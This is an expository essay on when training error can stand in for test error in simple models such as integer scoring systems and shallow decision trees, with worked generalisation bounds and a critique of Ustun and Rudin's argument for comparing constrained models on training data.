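# Training Error as a Guide to Test Error in Simple Models, and When to Trust It for Comparing Constrained Models

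## Training error, test error and the argument for comparing simple models on training data

A predictive model is a rule that uses the known facts of a case to guess an unknown one, such as whether a patient will have a stroke or a borrower will default. To fit a model, an analyst chooses a set of candidate rules, called the model class, and a measure of how badly a rule does. A computer then searches the model class for the rule that does best by that measure on the training data, which are past cases with known outcomes.

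The plainest measure is the share of cases a rule gets wrong. For a rule $f$ and $N$ training cases, each with known facts $x_i$ (its features) and an outcome $y_i$, *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (2013) defines two versions of it:

$$\text{training error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i], \qquad \text{true error} = \Pr[f(X)\neq Y]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one for a mistake and zero otherwise, and $(X, Y)$ is a new case from the same source as the training data. Some methods replace the share of mistakes with an average loss, a penalty that grows as the model's predicted probability moves away from the actual outcome. The distinction between training and test error stays the same.

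Nobody can compute the true error, because it covers cases that have not happened yet. Instead, the usual practice is to keep some recorded cases out of the fitting and count the mistakes on those. This gives the test error, which estimates the true error. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data this way the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

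### Why the training figure runs low

If a rule is written down before anyone looks at the data, its error on the training cases is a fair estimate of its true error, about as likely to be too high as too low. Fitting tends to make the estimate too low. If 1,000 rules that are no better than a coin toss are all scored on the same 100 cases, each has a true error of 50%, but the best will typically get only about 34 cases wrong. A search for the lowest training error will return that rule. Real model classes contain some rules that are actually good, but the one with the lowest training error is still selected partly by luck, which does not carry over to new cases.

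A fitted model's generalisation gap is its true error minus its training error. The gap varies with the training sample. Its average over many repeated samples is the optimism of the fitting method.

All this assumes that training cases and future cases are independent draws from one source. Ustun and Rudin (2019), whose argument the rest of this discussion examines, make the standard version of this assumption when they set up their problem in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*. The assumption is stronger than it sounds. One of their datasets comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns over $50,000. A rule fitted to it could do just as well on other records from that census but badly on today's earners, and testing it on held-out 1994 data would not reveal the problem.

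When cases are scarce, analysts turn to cross-validation because setting some aside for testing leaves fewer for fitting the model. Rudin and Ustun, in *Optimized Scoring Systems*, describe the common five-fold form. The analyst divides the data into five equal parts, fits a model on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. The average of the five results is the estimate. The analyst will use a model fitted to all the data, not any of these five. For this reason Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, treats cross-validation as a way of evaluating a fitting procedure rather than the particular rule it produces.

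### Scoring systems and shallow trees

A scoring system is a model that a person can work out by adding a few small whole numbers. Doctors use one called CHADS2 to judge stroke risk: one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for a previous stroke. A panel of experts chose those points. Ustun and Rudin's method chooses them from data, and one of its products, fitted to the records of 22,530 released prisoners, predicts arrest within three years of release:

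| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrests for local ordinance offences | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, a total of 1 means 50.0% and a total of 4 means 95.3%. Someone released at 22 with three prior arrests, none for a local ordinance offence, scores 2, a risk of 73.1%. Ustun and Rudin measure this score by its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is 0.701 on the training data and 0.697 in cross-validation, so the two agree closely here.

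A shallow decision tree is the other standard example. A made-up tree for the same task first checks whether the prisoner had five or more prior arrests, and if so predicts a new arrest. If not, it predicts a new arrest only if the prisoner was under 25 at release. Decision trees and scoring systems are closely related, and the 2013 paper on scoring systems shows one of its scores as a tree.

Both are easy to read, but the generalisation gap depends on how many rules the search could have chosen from, relative to the number of training cases, rather than on readability. Error bounds make this relation exact. Here, a "simple class" is one that is small relative to the number of training cases. A five-line score picked from billions of possible scores using 60 patients looks simple, but it comes from a class too large to count as simple with so few patients.

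A constraint removes rules from the class. Anyone can check some constraints, such as "at most four features", by reading the model, but checking others, such as equal error rates across groups, requires data. Either way, the drawback of a constraint is the rise in error when the best model that meets it replaces the best model without it. People want to measure this rise because they often have to decide whether to accept it, for instance when a hospital would like a shorter checklist.

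### Ustun and Rudin's argument

Most scoring systems in use come from experts' judgement or from rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that outputs a probability. Ustun and Rudin object that when such a score does badly, nobody can tell whether the rounding missed a better score or the requirements ruled out every good one.

Their method, RiskSLIM, replaces the shortcuts with an exact search. It solves

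$$\min_{\lambda \in \mathcal{L}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\langle\lambda,x_i\rangle}\right) + C_0\,\lVert\lambda\rVert_0$$

where $\lambda$ is the list of points, $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of permitted lists and each outcome $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The first term is the logistic loss, which is small when the score gives a high probability to what actually happened. The second adds a charge $C_0$ for every item the score uses. A constraint enters the problem as a smaller set $\mathcal{L}$. (The same two researchers' earlier method, which Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, presented, counts mistakes directly in place of the logistic loss.)

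The solver tracks the objective of the best score found so far, $V^{\text{best}}$, and a proven lower bound, $V^{\min}$, on the objective of any permitted score. The optimality gap is $(V^{\text{best}} - V^{\min})/V^{\text{best}}$. A gap of zero proves that no permitted score is better than the best one found, and this proof is the certificate of optimality. A gap of a few per cent is a weaker certificate, because it proves only that no permitted score has an objective more than that percentage lower.

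Ustun and Rudin's benchmarks show how much the certificate matters. On the census data, the solver stopped with a five-item score whose loss was 0.385 and whose optimality gap was 9.7%. A rival method, which rounded and then adjusted a large pool of logistic regressions, found a score under the same limits with a loss of 0.383. This is consistent with the 9.7% gap, which allows for a loss as low as about 0.348. But an analyst who saw a new constraint raise the loss by 0.01 on this dataset could not have told whether the constraint or the unfinished search caused the increase. On the mammography data the gap was 0.0%, so this doubt does not arise. The solver closed the gap on two of the six datasets at that model size.

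A certified score is the best on the training data that its constraints allow, so a poor fit can't be blamed on the solver. For a simple class such as risk scores, Ustun and Rudin write, "we can expect model performance on training data to generalize". An analyst can therefore compare the certified best scores under two sets of constraints to see how much performance is lost under the stricter set. Ustun and Rudin add that users can test whether performance generalizes, for example by cross-validation. For a seizure score they built for hospitals, their conclusion again depends on training performance being similar to cross-validated performance. In the introduction to the preprint, *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) limit the claim about measuring the effect of constraints to "settings where performance generalizes". The published introduction lacks that phrase.

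The half of the argument that concerns the solver is sound, within limits. A certificate covers only the training objective. On the mammography data, the certified score had the lowest training loss of the seven methods compared, but a crude rescale-and-round method had a slightly higher cross-validated AUC, 0.846 against 0.843. A single certificate also doesn't show that the constraints are to blame when a score performs badly, although Ustun and Rudin come close to claiming that it does. The features may simply hold little information about the outcome, in which case loosening the constraints would not help. Separating these cases requires a second certified model, fitted under looser constraints, and Ustun and Rudin recommend this comparison.

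However, this comparison favors the free model. The constrained model is chosen from a subset of the models that the free search covers, so if the solver finishes both searches, the constrained model's training objective is always equal to or higher than the free model's. This is true even if the constraint improves predictions on new cases.

### Levels and differences

Ustun and Rudin propose checking whether a model's training error is close to its error on new data. But they want to draw a conclusion about the difference between two models, which depends on whether the rise in training error from one to the other matches the rise in true error. These two questions can have different answers. In an invented example, an analyst fits one decision tree without constraints and another under a constraint, then tests both on the same held-out cases.

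| | Training error | Test error | Test minus training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tree | 18% | 24% | 6 points |
| Constrained tree | 20% | 22% | 2 points |

The constrained tree does two points worse than the free tree on the training data but two points better on the test data. We assume the test set has many thousands of cases, because with only 1,000, each test figure would have a standard error of about 1.3 points and the reversal might be due to chance. The free tree could fit more of the chance patterns in its training sample, so its performance dropped more on the test data, where those patterns were absent.

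The arithmetic behind the table is general. Write $T$ for training error, $G$ for the generalisation gap, and use the subscripts $c$ and $f$ for the constrained and the free model. Then

$$\text{true cost of the constraint} = (T_c - T_f) + (G_c - G_f)$$

The training comparison computes the first bracket and assumes the second is zero. In the example the first is $+2$ and the second is $2 - 6 = -4$. Training error can give the right difference between two models without being close to either model's test error, and being close to both doesn't quite guarantee the right difference. If both training errors were ten points too low, the difference would be exactly right. Suppose instead that the free tree's error goes from 18% in training to 21% in test, and the constrained tree's from 20% to 20.5%. Many analysts would call training and test error similar for both models and accept them, yet the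 training comparison still gets the sign of the difference wrong. Small gaps are reassuring only if they are small relative to the difference in test error between the models, which in these comparisons is often a point or two.

It also matters which model is cross-validated. An analyst who plans to deploy the constrained tree may cross-validate only that one, see a training error of 20% against a cross-validated error of 22%, and feel reassured, even though the misleading training error is the other tree's.

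Reversals like this occur in real data. Among the comparison models for the seizure project, a four-feature logistic regression had a training AUC of 0.771 and a cross-validated AUC of 0.742. After rescaling and rounding to whole-number points, the training AUC fell to 0.760 and the cross-validated AUC rose to 0.761. This is only a hint, because neither model had a certificate and the ranges across the five folds overlap heavily.

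Wager's work on cross-validation suggests that the difference between two models' errors may be easier to estimate than either error itself. He simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,600 cases each and compared boosting with regression forests. The forests were more accurate, but the cross-validated errors of the two methods had almost the same distribution across datasets, so a forest's error on its own gave very little information. Within each dataset, though, the difference between the two errors consistently favoured the forests. Most of the variation came from noise in the outcomes, which raised or lowered both errors together, so subtracting one from the other removed it.

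Subtracting the two models' training errors also removes the shared noise, but not the difference in their optimism. In Wager's derivation, the term that links the noise in an outcome to the model's mistake averages out to zero because, in cross-validation, the model making the prediction was not fitted to that case. On training data it was, so the term does not average out, and its size depends on how freely each model could fit. Subtraction therefore cancels only the part of the error that the two models have in common, and the second bracket above remains.

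*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) points out that standard cross-validation struggles to distinguish the best model of a fixed size from one that overfits slightly. The difference between them is about as small as the noise in the comparison, and the chance of choosing the wrong one does not vanish as the data grow. Much the same problem arises when a constraint does not reduce accuracy, since the constrained model is then the best one and the unconstrained model overfits slightly. Wager's favourable result assumes a clearer difference between the models.

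## How class size limits the gap between training and true error

A short probability argument gives an upper bound on the generalisation gap, based on the size of the model class, the number of training cases, and the risk the analyst will accept that the bound is wrong.

### One model, written down in advance

A single model chosen before anyone sees the data is either right or wrong on each of the $n$ training cases, and the chance that it is wrong is its true error. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares estimating this error to estimating the bias of a coin from $n$ tosses.

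Hoeffding's inequality limits how unlucky the tosses can be. Call the gap $D$. For any positive number $s$, the chance that $D$ reaches $\varepsilon$ is at most the expected value of $e^{snD}$ divided by $e^{sn\varepsilon}$. Because the cases are independent, that expected value is a product of $n$ factors, one per case, and each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ because a mistake counts for something between 0 and 1. The chance is therefore at most $e^{ns^2/8 - sn\varepsilon}$. This is smallest at $s = 4\varepsilon$, which gives

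$$\Pr[\text{true error} - \text{training error} \ge \varepsilon] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

If we set the right-hand side equal to an acceptable risk $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we find that the gap is below $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 12.2 percentage points for 100 cases and 0.7 points for 32,561.

### Why the winner of a search needs more

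When the 1,000 rules that are no better than a coin toss are all scored on the same 100 cases, the best of them typically gets about 34 wrong. Its gap is therefore about 16 points, well over the 12.2-point limit from Hoeffding's inequality for a single rule. The inequality is still correct. Any one rule has only about a 0.6% chance of making 37 mistakes or fewer, which is what it takes to exceed the limit. But about six of the 1,000 rules will do so, and the search picks the rule with the fewest mistakes.

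The inequality doesn't apply to that rule because we used the training cases to choose it instead of fixing it in advance. Seldin compares this to a contest in which many archers each shoot once and the best shot earns a place on the team. If enough poor archers compete, one of them will probably hit the bullseye and take a good archer's place.

The remedy is a guarantee that holds for every model in the class at the same time, so that it covers the winner whichever model that turns out to be. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This is the union bound. Applied to a class $F$ containing $|F|$ models, it gives

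$$\Pr[\text{some } f \in F \text{ has a gap of at least } \varepsilon] \le |F|\, e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ again and solving, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in $F$ satisfies

$$\text{true error} - \text{training error} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|F| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the coin-toss rules, the upper limit on the gap is now 22 points, which is above the observed gap of 16. The guarantee holds however the model was chosen, whether RiskSLIM certified the score, a heuristic found it, or a doctor chose it by judgment.

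The bound on the gap depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes that logarithm as the number of bits needed to specify one member of the class. A model that takes far fewer bits to describe than there are training cases can't store an arbitrary column of outcomes, so if it fits the outcomes well, they probably contain a real pattern.

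The same calculation applies to held-out data once an analyst uses them to choose a model. The ceiling on the gap is 3.9 points when the analyst scores one finished model on 961 held-out cases. If the analyst scores 20 models on those cases and keeps the best, the held-out set becomes a training set for a class of 20 models, and the ceiling rises to 5.6 points.

### Counting scoring systems

Each score in this example uses exactly five of $d$ features, each worth a nonzero whole number of points from −5 to 5, plus a whole-number intercept from −100 to 100. There are $\binom{d}{5}$ ways to pick the features, $10^5$ ways to assign the points and 201 possible intercepts. In Ustun and Rudin's benchmarks, the census data have 36 features and 32,561 cases, and the mammography data have 14 features and 961 cases. The last row of the table uses the mammography features with a hypothetical sample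 of 60 patients.

| | Scores in the class | Ceiling for one fixed score | Ceiling for every score at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 32,561 cases | 7.6 trillion | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |
| Mammography, 961 cases | 40 billion | 3.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Mammography features, 60 cases | 40 billion | 15.8 points | 47.8 points |

All three rows use $\delta = 0.05$. The census class is nearly 190 times as large as the mammography class, but its ceiling is more than five times lower because the census data have 34 times as many cases. Specifying one score in the census class takes 43 bits, compared with 32,561 yes/no outcomes in the data. Specifying one of the 40 billion scores in the mammography class takes 36 bits, which is very little compared with 961 outcomes but more than half of the 60 bits needed to record the outcomes of 60 patients. The ceiling for those 60 patients is almost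 useless, since a coin toss has an error of 50%.

Tightening the requirements on the census score barely changes the ceiling on the gap between its training and true error. Limiting the score to four features instead of five removes more than 98% of the possible scores but lowers the ceiling only from 2.2 points to 2.1. Adding cases lowers the ceiling more, though slowly. Bringing it down to one point for five-feature scores would take about 163,000 cases.

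These figures apply only to classification error. Hoeffding's inequality covers averages of independent values between 0 and 1, and the error rate is such an average. The AUC is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative case, and these pairs are not independent because each case appears in many of them. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies, compares groups of cases. Both need separate theorems, so this bound does not predict the close agreement between the prisoner score's training and cross-validated AUC.

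RiskSLIM minimizes the average logistic loss, which can exceed 1. If the five features are yes/no facts, the loss on a single case can reach about 125 under these limits, and the ceiling grows by the same factor. For the census data, the ceiling is about 2.8 on a loss that was 0.385 in training. The bound does apply to a RiskSLIM score used as a yes/no rule. Moving the cut-off by a whole point is the same as changing the intercept, and the count already includes the intercepts.

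### The theorems for SLIM

Ustun and Rudin state the finite-class bound for scoring systems in their paper on SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model), the earlier method that counts mistakes directly. Their basic theorem is the inequality above with $|F|$ replaced by $|\mathcal{L}|$, the number of permitted lists of points. In one of the sets they give as typical, every coefficient, including the intercept, can be any whole number from −10 to 10. With that set and no limit on the number of features, the ceiling on the gap is 4.2 percentage points for the census data and 15.9 for the mammography data.

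A second theorem uses SLIM's penalty $C_0$ for each feature to shrink the class. A list of zeros has no penalty but gets every case wrong, because SLIM counts ties as errors, so its objective is exactly 1. The best list's objective can't be higher, so its penalties add up to at most 1 and it uses at most $1/C_0$ features. The bound therefore only has to count lists within that limit. This is valid because the set of such lists doesn't depend on the data, even though the best list does.

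How much the theorem helps depends on the penalty for each feature. A penalty of 0.01 means that a feature must remove at least one mistake in every 100 cases to be included, which limits the score to 100 features. That excludes nothing when only 14 or 36 are available. Guaranteeing at most five features this way would take a penalty above 1/6. An explicit limit of five does the same without requiring each feature to cut the error by about 17 points. A larger penalty lowers the upper bound on the gap between training and true error, and in that sense Ustun and Rudin are right to conclude that it gives better generalization. The true error can still rise, because a larger penalty also tends to raise the training error.

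The third theorem uses the fact that different lists of points can produce the same predictions. For example, with no intercept, giving two features 2 points each produces the same predictions as giving them 1 point each. SLIM adds a tiny penalty on the size of the points so that it always returns the smaller list, whose numbers are coprime (they have no common divisor greater than 1). The bound therefore needs to count only coprime lists.

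The idea is sound, but the count in the theorem is too low. It uses Farey points, lists of fractions from 0 up to but not including 1, with a common denominator no larger than the maximum number of points, $\Lambda$. When $\Lambda = 1$, the only such list is all zeros, so the theorem gives the same ceiling as for one fixed model. But with 14 features there are 4,782,968 nonzero lists made of −1, 0 and 1, all of them coprime, and a search over them can overfit. A correct count excludes few models. Of the 100,000 ways to assign nonzero points from −5 to 5 to five features, 1,088 have a common divisor, and excluding those leaves the ceiling at 11.9 points.

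Small sets of points have a drawback, which another theorem in the SLIM paper addresses. Ustun and Rudin prove that for any linear classifier with real-valued coefficients, there is one with whole-number coefficients that makes no more training mistakes, as long as

$$\Lambda > \frac{X_{\max}\sqrt{P}}{2\gamma_{\min}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of features, $X_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector in the training data, and $\gamma_{\min}$ is the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest training case. For five yes/no features and a nearest case at distance 0.1, points up to 26 are enough, ignoring the intercept. Raising the limit from 5 to 26 increases the mammography bound only from 11.9 to 13.6 percentage points. So when rounding to very small numbers visibly hurts the fit, the bound gives little reason to insist on them.

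### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

A linear model whose coefficients can be any real numbers belongs to an infinite class, so the finite-class bound doesn't limit the gap between its training and true error. We can instead count the distinct ways the models in the class label the sample. As Seldin explains, $n$ cases can be used to distinguish two models only if the models label at least one case differently. Choosing among models that label every case the same way doesn't depend on the data, so it adds no bias. There are at most $2^n$ labelings of $n$ cases, and many infinite classes can produce far fewer.

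The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the size of a model class by the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A straight line in the plane can separate three points under all eight labelings if the points don't lie in a row. No set of four points allows all sixteen, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3. For linear models with $d$ features and an intercept, it is $d+1$.

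If a class has VC dimension $h$ and there are at least $h$ cases, it can produce at most $(en/h)^h$ labelings. The logarithm of that number takes the place of $\ln|F|$. One standard form of the result, due to Vapnik, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in the class satisfies

$$\text{true error} - \text{training error} \le \sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln\frac{2n}{h}+1\right)+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{n}}$$

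The $2n$ appears because the proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. For a linear model with real coefficients on all the features, the upper bound on the gap is 9.9 points on the census data ($h = 37$) and 31 points on the mammography data ($h = 15$).

The VC dimension often tracks the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. The rule "predict yes when $\sin(\theta x)$ is positive" has one feature and one parameter, $\theta$. Its VC dimension is infinite, because any number of points can be placed so that each possible labeling has a $\theta$ that produces it.

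### A linear model can fit anything

If there are at least as many features as training cases, and no case's feature vector is a linear combination of the others', a linear model can fit any set of training outcomes exactly. Fitting $n$ cases means solving $n$ equations in at least $n$ unknowns, and a solution always exists because the feature vectors are linearly independent.

Even with only two patients and two measurements, a linear model can fit opposite sets of labels. If the first patient measures (1, 0) and the second (1, 1), weights of 1 and −2 give totals of 1 and −1, and weights of −1 and 2 reverse both predictions. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a general version for a synthetic model of data. For each case, some set of weights gives 1 on that case and 0 on all the others. Adding these sets together, each with the sign of its case's label, fits every label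 exactly.

A linear probe is a small linear model that predicts some property from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fits probes to Llama 3.3 70B to predict, from the activations just before its reply, whether it will ask a clarifying question or give an answer. Each probe has 8,192 inputs but only 100 training examples, so it can fit the training data perfectly whether or not the activations contain any signal. In five-fold cross-validation, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so guessing scores 0.5) ranges from 0.63 at the first layer to 0.87 at the best one. The paper also shuffles the labels 200 times and repeats the whole procedure each time. From layer 16 onward, balanced accuracy is higher with the real labels than with any of the shuffles.

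*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labeled activations in such work are often nearly linearly separable, so a linear model can fit the labels with few or no mistakes. Test accuracy still varied widely. With a preset penalty on large weights, probes at the best layer of six language models scored about 99% or more on the Cities dataset but only 65% to 70% on Common. Choosing the penalty's strength on validation data raised test accuracy on Common by 4 to 8 points in all six models. Training error could not have guided that choice, because loosening the penalty never makes the training fit worse.

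So a linear model does not necessarily come from a simple class. A five-item score fitted to 32,561 census records and a probe fitted to 100 prompts are both linear, but the theory limits the gap between training and true error to about two percentage points for the score and sets no limit for the probe.

### Optimal decision trees

Shallow trees fall between the finite and infinite cases. A split such as "age above 24.7" can use any real number as its threshold, so the class is infinite, but moving a threshold between two neighbouring ages in the data does not change how the training cases are split. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (Xu, Ghosh and Tan, 2026) therefore restricts thresholds to observed values. Each split then picks one of $d$ features and one of $n$ cases to supply the threshold. A tree with at most $L$ leaves, the end points where it makes its predictions,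 can divide the data in at most $(dn)^L$ ways. The logarithm of this bound, $L\ln(nd)$, appears in all the paper's results.

Their theorems concern the tree with the lowest training error among all trees with at most $L$ leaves. The best conceivable rule makes some mistakes too, since the features rarely determine the outcome, so they measure excess error, the amount by which a tree's true error exceeds that minimum. Let $E_L$ be the smallest excess error that any tree with at most $L$ leaves could have. For classification, with probability at least $1-e^{-u}$ and for every $L$ at once, the fitted tree satisfies

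$$\text{excess error} \le E_L + C\sqrt{\frac{L\ln(nd)+u}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant that they don't specify. The first term falls as the tree gets more leaves, and the second grows. If few cases have a true probability near 50%, where the right prediction is a close call, the second term shrinks faster with more data, at a rate that can approach $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

They also work out how much having to search for the tree increases the error term. For predicting a number instead of a class, the term would be of order $L/n$ if an analyst already knew the best way to divide up the data and only had to fill in the leaves. Searching multiplies it by about $\ln(nd)$, which is about 9.5 for the 14 features and 961 cases of the mammography data, ignoring constants.

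Optimal trees learn as fast as any method can, up to logarithmic factors, when the target's smoothness and relevant features differ from one region of the data to another. Xu and colleagues also prove slower rates for regression with heavy-tailed noise.

The theory supports treating shallow trees as a simple class. As $n$ outgrows $L\ln(nd)$, the fitted tree's true error approaches that of the best tree of the same size. This result applies only to trees that minimize the training objective, so it doesn't cover trees built by greedy methods, which pick one split at a time and never revisit it. It also can't be used to calculate a numerical bound for a particular dataset, because $C$ is unspecified.

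### When the bounds apply

All these results require training and future cases to come from the same source, so a bound computed on the 1994 census gives no guarantee for today's earners.

These bounds also hold only if the cases are independent, and a large file may hold fewer independent cases than it has rows. If the 961 mammography records were three near-identical scans from each of about 320 women, $n$ should be about 320, and the ceiling on the gap would be 21 points instead of 12.

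The class must be fixed before anyone looks at the data, and this is the condition analysts break most easily. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 candidate measurements. An analyst finds the 14 most strongly related to the outcome in the training data, fits a five-feature score to those 14, and counts 40 billion possible scores. Different data would have produced a different 14, so the search covered every five-feature score on all 1,000 measurements. With 961 cases, the ceiling on the gap for that larger class is 16.1 points, compared with 11.9 for the class the analyst counted.

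Thresholds raise the same problem, because a scoring system needs yes/no items and someone has to decide where "elevated blood pressure" begins. A cut-off taken from medical guidelines does not raise the bound on the gap. If the analyst instead tries 50 cut-offs for each measurement and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, the class has $50^5$ times as many scores, and the bound rises to 15.6 points. In both examples, the bound is valid again once we count everything the procedure could have produced. Xu and colleagues treat thresholds in trees similarly. Counting does not work when the choices were informal, as when an analyst drops a feature because its plot looked odd, since nobody can list the choices the analyst would have made with other data.

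An analyst can leave some choices open if the bound accounts for them in advance. Seldin presents a version called Occam's razor bound, in which the analyst divides the risk $\delta$ among the models in any proportions, and models with a larger share get a lower ceiling. To let the data decide how many features to use, from one to ten, the analyst can give each number of features a tenth of the risk. For a five-feature score on the mammography data, this raises the ceiling from 11.9 to 12.4 points. The shares must be set before seeing the data, because moving them afterwards toward the models that happened to fit well brings back the problem that the bound was meant to solve.

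### Why a high ceiling does not mean a large gap

With an upper bound of 11.9 points, the actual gap could still be one point, or even negative. The bound has to hold for every data source, including those whose features are pure noise, and each step of the derivation loosens it so that it does.

The union bound is the loosest step. It adds up each model's chance of a misleading training error as if these events never overlapped. This is nearly right for 1,000 unrelated coin-toss rules, so the bound of 22 points is not far above the typical gap of 16. If the 1,000 rules were copies of a single rule, the bound would still be 22 points, but the expected gap would be zero. Scoring systems fall between these two cases. Two scores that share four of their five items make mostly the same predictions, so chance affects their training errors in mostly the same way.

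Many scores make identical predictions. If all five features are yes/no, the points and intercept can be set in about 20 million ways, but a weighted sum with a cut-off can express only 94,572 different rules. Counting distinct rules instead of point settings cuts the mammography class from 40 billion to at most 190 million. The ceiling on the gap depends on the logarithm of the class size, so it falls only from 11.9 to 10.7 percentage points. The remaining rules also overlap heavily in their predictions, which counting can't capture.

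Hoeffding's inequality also treats every model as if its mistakes varied as much as fair coin tosses, but the training error of a model with low true error varies less from sample to sample. If a score in the mammography class made no training mistakes, the bound would only have to account for the chance that a bad model got every case right by luck. For a model with true error $\varepsilon$, that chance is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and using it would lower the ceiling from 11.9 points to 2.8.

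The gaps that researchers measure on real data are usually well below these ceilings. A low ceiling, like the one for the census scores, is therefore good evidence that training error is close to true error. When the ceiling is high, the gap could be large or small, so the analyst has to measure it.

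## When a difference in training error carries over to new data

The change in test error from adding a constraint equals the change in training error plus the constrained model's generalisation gap minus the unconstrained model's. Comparing training errors is therefore nearly right when the two gaps differ by much less than the training errors do. A one-point difference between the gaps hardly matters if the constraint raises training error by six points, but it can reverse the conclusion if the constraint raises training error by half a point.

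The finite-class bound limits the gap between training and true error for each model separately. Hoeffding's inequality works in both directions, so a slightly wider version of the bound keeps every training error in the class within some margin of the true error. For scores with at most five features, that margin is 2.3 points on the census data and 12.1 on the mammography data. In the worst case, one model's training error is too high by the full margin and the other's is too low by the same amount, so the difference between them is off by twice the margin, or 4.5 and 24.2 points. This is usually far too pessimistic, because an unusually easy or hard training sample tends to shift both models' training errors in the same direction.

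### Why a constraint never lowers the best training error

An exact unconstrained search also covers every model that meets the constraint, so whatever the data, the best constrained model can't have lower training error than the best unconstrained one. An increase in training error is therefore expected, and only its size is informative.

Even the size of a rise in training error has to be compared with the rise that chance alone would produce. If a requirement excludes 990 of the 1,000 coin-toss rules, the best of the remaining ten typically gets about 42 of the 100 cases wrong, compared with about 34 for the best of all 1,000. The requirement raises training error by about eight percentage points but does not change the true error.

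The sign of the training difference is known in advance only for the quantity that the solver minimizes. RiskSLIM minimizes the logistic loss plus a penalty for each feature, so adding a constraint can't lower that total, but it can reduce the number of training mistakes or raise the training AUC. The sign is also unknown in advance when neither class of models contains the other. For example, "at most four features" and "every item worth exactly one point" each allow scores that the other forbids, so either could have the lower training error.

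Training data are enough to show that a constraint doesn't increase test error in one case: when the unconstrained search returns a score that already meets the constraint, so the two models are the same.

### When the solver stops early

An unfinished search adds a second source of error, on top of the difference between the gaps. With $V^{\text{best}}$ and $V^{\min}$ from each of the two searches, the training cost between the true optima lies in the range

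$$V^{\min}_c - V^{\text{best}}_f \;\le\; \text{training cost} \;\le\; V^{\text{best}}_c - V^{\min}_f$$

and it can't be below zero. On the census data, where the free search stopped at a loss of 0.385 and could not rule out 0.348, a certified constrained score with a loss of 0.395 would seem to cost 0.010, but the cost could be anything up to 0.047. The rival method's score, with a loss of 0.383, narrows the range from below, to 0.012. Any model that anyone finds can be used this way, whether or not it comes with a certificate.

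If the free search stops early enough, the constrained model may even have the lower training objective. That proves the free search failed, since it could have returned the constrained model. The remedy is to start the free search from the constrained model. The free model's training objective then can't be higher, although the comparison may still understate how much the constraint raises it.

Ustun and Rudin show how much the result depends on the algorithm and the time allowed, using a synthetic dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 features. A standard cutting-plane method, which replaces the loss with a growing set of flat approximations, stalled at its 86th step, and after six hours its best score was still far from optimal. Their own method found a score within 10% of the best objective after 9 minutes and the best score after 234 minutes, then spent the remaining time trying to prove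 that no better score existed. So a score can be good even when its optimality gap is large.

### Two models chosen in advance

Suppose now that someone wrote down both models before seeing the data. Score each case $+1$ if only the constrained model gets it wrong, $-1$ if only the free model does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these scores is the difference in error between the models, and its expected value is the true difference, $D$. Let $q$ be the share of cases on which exactly one model is right. The square of a score is 1 on those cases and 0 on the rest, so its average is $q$ and the variance of a score is $q - D^2$. With $n$ independent cases,

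$$\text{standard error of the difference} = \sqrt{\frac{q - D^2}{n}}$$

Suppose only the constrained model is wrong on 3% of cases and only the free model is wrong on 2%, so that $D$ is one point and $q$ is 5%. The standard error is about 0.7 points with 1,000 cases and 0.22 points with 10,000. A one-point difference is therefore easy to miss with 1,000 cases, but it is four and a half standard errors from zero with 10,000.

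The formula does not include the overall error rates. If both models were wrong on about 20% of cases and the analyst tested each on a separate set of 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, two and a half times as large as when both are tested on the same cases. Using the same cases removes the chance variation the models share, which is the effect Wager found when he compared forests with boosting. The remaining variation depends on how often the models disagree. Two models with identical error rates that disagree on 30% of cases have a standard error of 1.7 points with 1,000 shared cases.

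Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, apply this reasoning to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with a standard test set of 10,000 images. In their example, one classifier makes 200 mistakes and another makes 170. The first misclassifies 40 images that the second gets right, and the second misclassifies 10 that the first gets right. We can conclude with 95% confidence that the first is worse, even if this is one of 4,545 comparisons on the same images. But after only 50 experiments, the confidence interval for the first classifier's error rate is 2% ± 0.5%, too wide to distinguish it from the second's 1.7%.

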